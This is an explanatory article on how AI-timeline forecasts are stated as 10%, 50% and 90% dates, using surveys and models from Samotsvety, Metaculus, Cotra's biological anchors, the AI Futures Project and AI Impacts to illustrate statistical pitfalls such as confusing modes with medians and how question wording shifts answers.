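# Percentile forecasts of AI timelines: giving 10%, 50% and 90% dates instead of a single year

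## What the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of an arrival date mean

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach an advanced milestone, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Many forecasters give several dates instead of one, typically the years by which they think there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AGI will have arrived. Forecasts from the forecasting group Samotsvety, the prediction site Metaculus and Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which is based on the computing power that advanced AI might need, can all be read this way.

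Suppose a forecaster says 10% by 2028, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2070, counting each date to the end of the year. She thinks there is a one in ten chance that AGI will arrive by the end of 2028, and that it is as likely as not to arrive by the end of 2035. She also thinks there is a one in ten chance that it still won't have arrived by the end of 2070. Her forecast therefore gives a 40% chance that AGI arrives between 2029 and 2035, and another 40% chance that it arrives between 2036 and 2070.

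Let F(t) be the chance that AGI has arrived by date t. F never falls over time, since an AGI that has arrived by 2035 has also arrived by 2036. The percentile year t_q is the date at which F(t_q) = q, so this forecaster's three dates mean that F(2028) = 0.1, F(2035) = 0.5 and F(2070) = 0.9. The span from the 10th to the 90th percentile year, here 2028 to 2070, is her 80% range. Some forecasters instead publish the quartile range, which runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile year. It holds only half of the probability, so it makes the same beliefs look more precise.

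A median alone doesn't show how likely an early arrival is, which can matter for planning. For example, two forecasters, Ines and Tom, might both have a median of 2040, while Ines's 10% date is 2028 and Tom's is 2036. If a government programme starts in January 2027 and needs ten years to finish, Tom's forecast gives a 10% chance that AGI arrives before the programme is ready. Ines's gives a chance of about 37%, assuming a straight line between her 10% and 50% dates.

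### Median, most likely year and mean

The median is the 50th percentile year. The mode, or most likely year, is the year in which the cumulative probability F rises fastest. The mean is the average of all possible arrival dates, weighted by their probabilities. These three are the same for a symmetrical bell curve, but AGI forecasts are rarely symmetrical. AGI can't arrive earlier than now, but it can arrive decades or centuries after the median, so the curve has a short early side and a long late tail.

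The invented forecaster's probability accumulates at 5.7 percentage points a year between 2028 and 2035 and at 1.1 points a year between 2035 and 2070, so her most likely year comes before her median. Her mean depends almost entirely on where the last 10% falls, which she hasn't specified. If the probability is spread evenly within each stretch and the last 10% falls around 2085, the mean is about 2045. Moving that 10% to around 2500 raises the mean to about 2086 but leaves the median at 2035.

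The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) is the best-known example of a most likely year being mistaken for a median. It is a detailed scenario in which AI passes human ability at every cognitive task by the end of 2027, and many readers took the title as a prediction that this would probably happen by then. The team added a note in November 2025 saying that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

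The record from April 2025 supports the claim that 2027 was a modal year rather than a median, most firmly for Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author. Scott Alexander, one of his co-authors, wrote at the time in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander put the other authors' medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives April 2025 medians for AGI of 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for his co-author Eli Lifland. In an interview with Filan (2026), *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said less precisely that everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years or close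 to the modal one.

When the authors revised their forecasts, several newspapers confused the mode with the median. They compared the old modal year, 2027, with new medians, or with the output of a new model run with median settings, and reported the difference as the delay. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, so measuring from 2027 overstates the delay by a year.

Picking the most likely year for AGI also differs from writing a story in which each step is the most likely one. Lifland gave Filan the example of a wild event with a 3% chance of happening each month. An author who always chooses the likelier outcome will never include it, yet the chance of at least one such event over thirty months is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. Such a story also understates delays, because a step can run late by more than it can run early. A scenario in which every step takes its most likely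 time will therefore tend to finish before its author's median date. Lifland said the team tried to avoid making the story too uneventful, but probably didn't go far enough.

Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, discusses Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's probability curve peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divides the same curve by US presidential terms and gets 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would therefore be wrong about two times in three. Ord thinks "no idea when it will happen" understates the information in the curve, but is still a better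 summary than "4 years", which most people would take to mean three to five.

### Where the 10/50/90 question came from

Early polls of AI researchers asked each person for a single estimate. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes several of them. In the early 1970s, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked sixty-seven computer scientists how many years it would take computers to reach adult human-level intelligence. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 123 people voted on when machines could first simulate every aspect of human intelligence; 41% chose more than fifty years and 41% chose never. Polls like these show how much people disagree, but not how sure each person was of their answer.

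By 2009, researchers had begun to ask for probabilities. Seth Baum and two colleagues surveyed 21 participants in a conference on AGI about several milestones. The dates for a 50% chance were 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam, 2040 for the Turing test (passing for human in conversation) and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize. At a conference in 2011, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used the now standard form, asking by what year respondents would assign a 10%, 50% and 90% chance to human-level machine intelligence, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. The median 50% date among the 35 replies was 2050.

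Müller and Bostrom reused that form so that they could compare results, and put it to a larger group in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two AGI conferences in Oxford, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. They got 170 replies. Their milestone, which they called "high-level machine intelligence", was a machine able to do most jobs no worse than an ordinary person does them. The later AI Impacts surveys use the same name for a stricter milestone. For each of the three probabilities, respondents picked a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked a box marked "never".

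| Stated chance | Median year | Mean year | Standard deviation | Ticked "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2036 | 59 years | 2 people (1.2%) |
| 50% | 2040 | 2081 | 153 years | 7 people (4.1%) |
| 90% | 2075 | 2183 | 396 years | 28 people (16.5%) |

These medians and means are taken across people, whereas the earlier ones described a single person's curve, but the answers are lopsided in the same way because they could be as late as 5000 but no earlier than 2012. One late answer can move the mean a lot, which is a good reason to quote the medians. At the 90% mark, 142 people gave a year, so if one of them switched from 2075 to 5000, the mean would rise by about twenty years and the median would not change.

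The medians are flawed too, because Müller and Bostrom left out the 28 people who answered "never". If "never" counts as later than any year on the form, which seems the natural reading, the median of all 170 answers falls at roughly the 60th percentile of the years people gave, which is 2075 or later. Sceptics may also have declined to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker at one of the conferences, refused to answer what he called a biased questionnaire. Müller and Bostrom followed up with a sample of 28 people who had not replied and found no sign that they expected later dates, but only three answered, so this is weak evidence.

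### When the curve stops short of 90%

Some of the 28 people may have been objecting to the question. Taken literally, however, "never" at the 90% mark is a coherent answer. It means that F(t) levels off below 0.9, not that AGI is impossible.

Let p be the chance that the event ever happens, and let G(t) be the chance that it has happened by t, given that it ever happens. The overall chance that it has happened by t is then F(t) = p × G(t), which can never exceed p. Someone with p = 0.8 therefore has a median but no 90% date. For any probability q below p, the date when F reaches q is the t where G(t) = q/p. With p = 0.8, the overall median is the 62.5th percentile of G, which can be many years later than the median of G.

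A recent example comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May 2026 of whether more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. AGI here meant a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The forecasts therefore date an agreement among panelists, which could come later than the system itself. The median expert gave this agreement an 80% chance, as did superforecasters. Assuming the panel does reach agreement, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would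 do so by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

"Experts expect AGI by 2050" is thus a statement with an "if" in front of it. Multiplying by 0.8 removes the "if".

| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, midway between 2050 and 2065, but does not reach 90% before 2100. The question did not cover later years, so a 90% date might still exist after 2100.

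Multiplying a panel's median answers to two questions gives only an illustrative figure, because the two medians may come from different people. Suppose three panelists give AGI before 2100 a 50%, 80% and 95% chance and, in the same order, give a 70%, 50% and 20% chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes before 2100. Multiplying each person's two answers gives a 35%, 40% and 19% chance of AGI by 2050, with a median of 35%, but multiplying the two medians gives 40%. Calculating the actual overall median requires each panelist's pair of answers.

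Other conditions are easier to miss because forecasters often attach no probability to them. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges that its authors had never been clear about whether their forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, and says they will now assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. On that assumption, one of them gives an 80% chance that by January 2035 there will be an AI that a leading company would rather keep for coding than its human programmers. A reader who sees a 30% chance of a serious slowdown, and who would lower the 80% to 40% if one occurred, would get an overall probability of 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40%, or 68%.

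### Three kinds of spread

A range of years can describe one person's uncertainty, the disagreement between people, or the sampling error of an average. Müller and Bostrom's survey contains all three. The median 10% and 90% dates are 2022 and 2075, and the 53-year gap between them is a rough measure of how unsure a typical respondent was. The standard deviation of the 50% dates, 153 years, measures disagreement between respondents, though a few very distant dates inflate it greatly. Dividing 153 by the square root of the 163 people who gave a 50% date yields a standard error of about 12 years for the mean of 2081. The range "2081, give or take 12 years" would therefore describe how precisely the survey measured the average opinion, and hardly any respondent was that sure about when AGI would arrive.

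An averaged forecast curve doesn't show how much of its spread comes from disagreement between experts and how much from each expert's own uncertainty. If half of a panel is certain of 2030 and the other half is certain of 2060, the averaged curve is the same as if every member gave each date a 50% chance. The variance of an averaged curve is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that in LEAP's first results, across a wide range of questions about AI, each part made up roughly half of the total variation in expert forecasts. A chart that shows only the spread of experts' medians would leave out the half that comes from individual uncertainty.

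Sampling error, by contrast, shrinks as more people answer. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues had 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, an increase large enough to cut sampling error roughly in half if nothing else changes. The confidence band around the average forecast narrowed even though respondents' predictions had not converged, and the authors warn in the caption that the larger sample was the reason.

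## How forecasting groups, prediction sites and models produce the percentiles

An AGI date can come from a few people who know each other, from nearly two thousand users of a website, or from a model of computing costs. The method for turning people's answers or model inputs into percentiles can move a 90% date by decades.

### Samotsvety's eight forecasters

At the request of the research group Epoch AI, Samotsvety (2023) collected forecasts from eight of its members that January of when AGI would be developed, and published each person's answers along with the averages. It defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a human who is in the top 5% for general and specific knowledge and can consult experts. In an adversarial test, the judges try to identify the AI and the human participants try to show that they are human. The AI passes if at least half of the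 judges rate it as more human than at least a third of those participants. An AI might transform the economy long before it could fool such judges, so the forecasters could follow the spirit of the definition rather than its exact wording.

Each member gave the chance of AGI by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The average chances were 31%, 63% and 81%, and the average years were 2026, 2041 and 2164. No member's two sets of answers contradict each other, but some combine into an odd forecast. One member gave 10% by 2028, 39% by 2030 and 50% by 2034, which puts 29 percentage points into two years and only 11 into the next four.

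The average 90% date of 2164 leaves out two of the eight people. Neither had a 90% date, because both put the chance that AGI would ever arrive at between 80% and 90%, since some other catastrophe might come first. If they are counted as later than everyone else, the median 90% date of all eight is 2225, about sixty years after the published average.

Samotsvety also published a 95% interval for the 90% date, from 2008 to 2320. This interval measures disagreement among the six people, not when AGI will arrive. It is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, or 2164 ± 156 years. That formula suits a bell curve, but here it produced a lower limit fifteen years in the past, even though the earliest answer anyone gave was 2075.

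The forecasts also changed within a few months. A very similar set of members had earlier given a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042, whereas a straight line between the new averages for 2030 and 2050 gives about 50% by then. The members attributed the change to more time spent on the question, more thought about how progress might go year by year, and experience with the latest AI systems. They also warned that their track record came mostly from questions that resolve within twelve months, which is limited evidence of skill at forecasting 2041, let alone 2164.

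### Averaging years or averaging probabilities

Suppose one person thinks AGI will arrive between the start of 2030 and the end of 2034, with every date equally likely, and another thinks the same about 2060 to 2064. Her 10% and 90% dates are mid-2030 and mid-2034, and his are mid-2060 and mid-2064. Averaging their dates gives an 80% range from mid-2045 to mid-2049, when neither of them thinks AGI could arrive.

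Averaging their probabilities gives a very different answer. At the start of 2031 she gives a 20% chance that AGI has arrived and he gives 0%, so the average is 10%. At the end of 2063 she gives 100% and he gives 80%, so the average is 90%. The 80% range therefore runs from 2031 to 2063. The average stays at exactly 50% from the end of 2034 to the start of 2060, so there is no single median.

Averaged dates fairly describe how unsure a typical group member is, because they keep the average width of the members' ranges. Someone who trusts the members equally and wants one forecast to plan with should average the probabilities instead, because not knowing which member is right is part of the uncertainty. Averaging probabilities also works when a member has no 90% date, since that member can still give a probability for every year. For Samotsvety, the average probability of AGI by 2164 is around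 85% rather than 90%, if we draw straight lines between each member's stated points and hold the two members without a 90% date at just over 80%.

The method of averaging probabilities mattered much less in this case. Samotsvety also tried the geometric mean of the odds, a common method for pooling forecasts, and got 30%, 63% and 82% instead of 31%, 63% and 81%.

### Metaculus

Metaculus's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) has taken public forecasts since August of that year. Users draw a probability curve over possible dates, setting its centre and its spread on each side. They can add more curves with different weights, for instance to combine a good chance of AGI this decade with a long wait if that doesn't happen. The site keeps each user's latest forecast, gives more weight to recent ones and averages the probabilities, so the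 community forecast reflects both each user's uncertainty and the disagreement between users. Once a question resolves, Metaculus uses a logarithmic rule to score users on the probability they placed around the true date, averaged over the time the question was open.

Metaculus's AGI question stays open until the end of 2199. Users can put some probability beyond that date, and in February 2025 the community put 1.7% there. Someone who expects AGI in 2300 and someone who thinks it impossible would both use this option, so readers can't tell "very late" from "never" on the curve. Metaculus displays the median and the quartile range, and these dates are unaffected unless the share beyond 2199 grows past 25%.

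A single system must meet several criteria to count as general AI. *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, Manifold, requires the system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio. The system must also assemble a complicated model car from instructions, so the date depends on robotics as well as reasoning.

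The newest available Metaculus figure, from between July and October 2026, is a median of 8 November 2030 with a quartile range from March 2028 to October 2036, based on forecasts from about 1,900 people. The median was 4 April 2030 in February 2025, and a copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 shows September 2032. It therefore moved more than two years later in thirteen months, then almost two years earlier in at most seven. The quartile range shrank from about 11.5 years in February 2025 to 8.5 years, so users as a group became more confident even as their median moved back and forth.

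The same site has a question about "weakly general" AI, with easier criteria, and its median is 3 September 2027. A third question covers the number of months between weak AGI and superintelligence, and its median is 28. Adding the two medians would put superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. One reason for this odd result is that different people answer each question, and only 357 have forecast the gap. Adding medians is also unreliable in general, for much the same reason as multiplying them.

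### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Ajeya Cotra forecast when "transformative AI", meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, would arrive. She considered a model able to do almost everything that remote workers do, especially in scientific research. She estimated how much computation it would take to train one and when a developer would be able to pay for that much, rather than judging the date directly.

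Cotra estimated the amount of computation using comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. They included the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime and the computation all animal brains performed over the course of evolution. Each anchor was a spread of possible values covering several orders of magnitude. She combined the anchors in a weighted average, giving most of the weight to those based on neural networks of roughly brain-like size, trained on tasks lasting anywhere from seconds to years.

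Let C be the computation needed to train transformative AI with 2020 methods, and let A(t) be the amount a developer could afford in year t. A(t) is the money spent on the largest training run, times the computation each dollar buys, times the factor by which better algorithms have reduced the computation needed since 2020. The chance that transformative AI is affordable by year t is F(t) = P(C ≤ A(t)). As A(t) grows, it covers more of the possible values of C, so F(t) rises, and uncertainty about computation becomes uncertainty about the date.

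Cotra set aside a 10% probability that none of the anchors would be enough. F(t) therefore levels off at 90%, and the model can't provide a useful 90% date. Her central results were about a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

These are dates by which someone could afford to train transformative AI. They could be too early, because a company would still have to decide to spend the money, collect the data and get the training to work, and Cotra didn't try to model outside events that might halt progress. The dates could also be too late. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who rejected the whole approach, argued that if current methods were only going to succeed in the 2050s, people would probably find better ones before then. Cotra nevertheless treated the model's output as close to her own overall view at the time.

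### The yearly chance between two dates

In 2022 Cotra revised her forecast to 10% by about 2026, 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Her earlier forecast gave 15% by 2036, so the odds for that date rose by a factor of about three. Part of the increase comes from a change of milestone, which she ranked as the most important change. She had decided that an AI able to automate most machine learning research would be enough, because it could quickly produce the rest.

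A list of cumulative chances like this one also implies how likely the event is in any given year, provided it hasn't happened yet. If the chance is F₁ at one date and F₂ at a date n years later, the yearly chance is 1 − ((1 − F₂)/(1 − F₁))^(1/n). For Cotra's dates it comes to:

| Period | Points added per year | Yearly chance if it hasn't happened yet |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2030 | 1.25 | 1.4% |
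| 2030 to 2036 | 3.3 | 4.4% |
| 2036 to 2040 | 3.75 | 6.3% |
| 2040 to 2050 | 1.0 | 2.2% |

Readers objected to both ends of this pattern. Reaching 10% by 2026 from mid-2022 required a yearly chance of 2% to 3%, so the yearly chance would fall in the late 2020s before rising again, for no obvious reason. One reader suggested giving 5% for 2026, which raises the yearly chance for 2026 to 2030 to 2.7% and removes the dip. Another proposed moving the 10% date to 2027 or 2028. Cotra agreed that her number for 2026 looked a bit high but said such intuitions could change from day to day.

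Several readers also objected to the sharp fall in the yearly chance after 2040. On these numbers, if transformative AI has not arrived by 2040, the chance of it arriving in the following decade is only 20%, which they found too low. Cotra replied that high yearly chances followed by lower ones could make sense, because spending on training was rising fast from a low base and by the 2040s or 2050s would be too large to keep growing at that rate. A reader answered that this explains why the chance should fall at some point, but not why it should fall around 2040. Someone unsure when spending will slow should have a smoother curve. The objection seems right, and Cotra had herself said that the numbers were rough. They are best read as five separate judgements rather than as points on a carefully drawn curve.

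### Where the 2020 model went wrong

Cotra's model used a probability distribution for the computation needed but not for how fast affordable computation would grow. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for how quickly computing gets cheaper and how quickly algorithms improve, when both should have been distributions.

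By 2026 there was enough data to check those inputs. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found that Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation but far too low on algorithmic progress. She assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Her main source was a study of image-recognition models, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 68% a year. She lowered that figure, reasoning that researchers can improve on a narrow benchmark more easily than on a broad ability. Even the unadjusted figure would have been much too low. Astral Codex Ten attributes this to the choice of task, since later work found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

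According to the same review, effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. If AI were ten orders of magnitude short of the computation it needed, closing the gap would take about 18 years at the expected rate and just under 10 at the actual one. A model that allowed for both rates would have produced a much wider range of dates, with more probability on early ones. Cotra's model instead gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the median forecast of early 2026.

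AGI hasn't arrived by most of these definitions, so this is evidence against the model's inputs but doesn't settle whether its dates are wrong. The basic method did fairly well. When the analyst John Crox put recent data into researcher Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, it gave a date of 2030.

### The AI Futures Model and the latest forecasts

The AI Futures Project's model, released in December 2025, addresses Hobbhahn's complaint by using distributions for its inputs. It simulates many futures, each with different input values, and the percentiles come from the dates on which those futures reach a milestone. The main milestone is the Automated Coder, the project's name for an AI that a leading company would keep over its human programmers.

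A simplified version of the calculation uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling of "uplift minus one" every five months. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The full model also includes AI speeding up its own development, and makes separate forecasts from revenue and from the length of coding tasks that AI can do. AI Futures Project combines the forecasts as a weighted mixture, which is a way of averaging probabilities.

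Each author then adjusts the model's result by hand, so the published percentiles combine simulation and judgement. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were too confident, and lowered them to 60% and 80%. Eli Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown flaws in the model and possible shortages of training data.

By November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimates, compared them with simpler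 extrapolations, and concluded that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. In August Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that such AI would arrive before 2029. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The new dates depend heavily on one uncertain estimate, since METR would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Few simulations fit that estimate, and they come from a model whose failure Lifland and colleagues could not yet explain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

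The table uses the AI Futures Project's August figures because they are the most recent that include all three percentiles. The expert panel's dates assume that its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

| Forecast | Milestone | Made | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, average dates | Adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human | Jan 2023 | 2026 | – | 2041 | – | 2164 (six of eight people) |
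| Metaculus | General AI: Turing test, robotics and other tests | Jul–Oct 2026 | – | Mar 2028 | Nov 2030 | Oct 2036 | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Panel agrees that AGI exists | Apr–May 2026 | – | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 | – |
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo | Automated Coder, no deliberate slowdown | Aug 2026 | Jan 2027 | – | Nov 2027 | – | Apr 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, Halstead | Same | Aug 2026 | Jan 2027 | – | Jan 2029 | – | Jan 2050 |
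| AI Futures Project, Lifland | Same | Aug 2026 | Jun 2027 | – | Jan 2030 | – | Oct 2070 |

An Automated Coder could arrive well before AGI, so the lower rows aren't simply more optimistic forecasts of the same event. The widths of the ranges aren't directly comparable either, because Metaculus's 8.5 years cover 50% of the probability and Halstead's 23 years cover 80%. On a bell curve, an 80% range is about 1.9 times as wide as a 50% range, so Metaculus's 80% range would be about 16 years. The actual range is probably wider, because Metaculus's upper quartile is more than twice as far from the median as its lower quartile.

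## Why asking for a year and asking for a probability give different answers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times about when machines will outperform people at everything. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, its report on the newest survey, from 2024, describes respondents' views as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The 2023 survey was larger and its anonymised answers are public, so it is the best place to see how much a forecast depends on how the question is asked.

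The first survey, in 2016, had 352 respondents, all recent authors at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. A near-identical survey followed in 2022. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at one of five conferences or in one journal. It offered each person $50 and got 2,778 replies, a 15% response rate. It told them only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views about AI risk would have no special reason to take part.

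The main milestone was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to consider whether this was feasible, not whether anyone had adopted it, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of two forms of the question and used that form throughout. The fixed-probabilities form asked how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The fixed-years form asked for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. For other milestones the last period was 50 years; the 40 was an early mistake that AI Impacts kept to keep the surveys comparable.

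### Two groups, two forecasts

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the raw 2023 answers for HLMI. Seventy per cent of answers lie between the low and high columns.

| Question | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
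| Chance within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |

People who gave years said HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. People who gave probabilities put the chance at 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and got a 50% date of 2040 (17 years away) for the first group and 2057 (34 years away) for the second. Their published date of 2047 combines the two groups.

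If people had settled, coherent beliefs, the two forms of the question would give the same result. Each person would have one curve F(t), the probability of HLMI within t years, and would use it either to find the year for a given probability or the probability for a given year. Suppose half of a group gives a 50% date within the next 20 years. That half must also think the chance of HLMI within 20 years is at least 50%, so the group's median probability for 20 years should be 50% too. This holds however much the members disagree.

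People were assigned to the groups at random, and with 875 in one and 837 in the other, the groups are unlikely to have differed much by luck. The similar sizes also suggest that neither form made many more people drop out than the other. The difference in answers therefore probably comes from how the question was asked. The fixed-years form also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022, and for other milestones. When AI Impacts asked about automating the job of retail salesperson, the median chance by 2043 was 50%, but about 85% of the people who gave years put their 50% date in 2043 or earlier.

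The 17-year gap is larger than the best-known change between surveys, the 13-year fall in the HLMI median from 2022 to 2023. Wording didn't cause that fall, because both surveys used the same two forms of the question. Among people who gave years, the typical 50% date was about 12 years closer in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 one.

### What might cause the gap

Rounding is too small an effect to explain the gap of 20 percentage points at 20 years. Respondents clearly liked round numbers, but rounding to the nearest ten moves a probability by at most five points.

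Some people say 50% when they mean "I don't know". This could lower the answer for 40 years, where a straight line between the other group's medians gives about 77%. But at 10 and 20 years it would raise the medians of 10% and 30%, making the forecasts earlier, so it can't explain why people who gave probabilities were more cautious at all three dates.

Anchoring on the numbers in the question is harder to rule out. Respondents might have spread their percentages across whatever years they were given, or their years across whatever percentages they were given. They did not do this mechanically, since the median chance within 20 years was 50% for automating retail sales but 2% for automating every job. The numbers could still have shifted their answers. AI Impacts could test for this by giving some respondents 10, 20 and 40 years and others 20, 40 and 80. The accidental switch between 40 and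 50 years does not test for it, because the milestone changed too.

A few respondents misread the fixed-years question and gave probabilities that added up to 100%, as if each applied to a separate period rather than to everything up to that date. Grace and colleagues removed such answers only if the same person had also given probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible for a cumulative chance. That affected at most 67 people. Someone who made the same mistake with rising numbers, such as 10%, 30% and 60%, would have stayed in the data and appeared to expect HLMI later than they did. This would make the fixed-years question give later dates, but it could explain the gap only if many people made the mistake without being caught.

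The fixed-probabilities form may also encourage people to assume that HLMI will happen. Respondents have to say when the chance will reach 90%, and anyone who thinks it never will has to type "never" into a box meant for a number. AI Impacts recorded "never" as 100 million years, and the average answer for the 90% date was 457,000 years, which implies that only about four of the 875 people wrote "never". By contrast, 16.5% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents ticked "never" at 90%, though they were different people considering an easier milestone.

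Suppose, then, that people who give years ignore the chance that HLMI never arrives, while people who give probabilities include it. If that chance is 20%, a 50% probability within 20 years becomes 40%, which closes half the gap. A 40% chance would close the whole gap and give 46% within 40 years, close to the actual median of 50%. But 40% is a high chance that HLMI never arrives. The experts on the LEAP panel gave a 20% chance that their panel would not agree by 2100 that AGI exists, although HLMI is a stricter milestone. Ignoring the chance of "never" probably explains part of the gap at most.

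Many respondents may have had no settled forecast to report. Only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive, so most probably worked out an answer on the spot. That makes them easier to influence, but it doesn't explain why the fixed-years form always gives later dates, and the surveys were not designed to find out.

### Which answer to trust

Nobody can score the HLMI answers yet. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred. This is only weak evidence for the earlier dates that the fixed-probabilities form produces, because any method that gave earlier dates, even a bad one, would have looked good over that period.

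The surveys' 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, offer a fairer test. Respondents forecast these in both forms, and many should become feasible soon enough to check the forecasts. A good test would need to include tasks that became feasible late as well as early, and check the whole range of dates rather than just the median.

Until then, it seems best to treat the gap between the two forms as part of the uncertainty. "A 50% chance in 17 to 34 years, depending on how we asked" is a more honest summary of the 2023 survey than "2047". AI Impacts' *FAQ* advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates. AI Impacts has kept both forms because earlier surveys showed that the wording mattered. If it had dropped one, the results would have looked more consistent but would not have been more reliable.

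### Every task or every job

Changing the milestone made a much bigger difference. AI Impacts asked other respondents about full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. This question was also about feasibility rather than adoption.

| Survey | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
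| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

Jobs are made of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, and FAOL should come no later than HLMI. But in 2023 the 50% date for FAOL was 69 years later than the one for HLMI. The gap appears in both forms of the question. People who gave years put the 50% date 20 years away for HLMI and 70 years away for FAOL, while people who gave probabilities put the chance within 20 years at 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

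*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats this gap as a framing effect. But it describes HLMI using Müller and Bostrom's easier definition. Under that definition, much of the gap could be a real difference between milestones. The case for a framing effect depends on AI Impacts' own wording.

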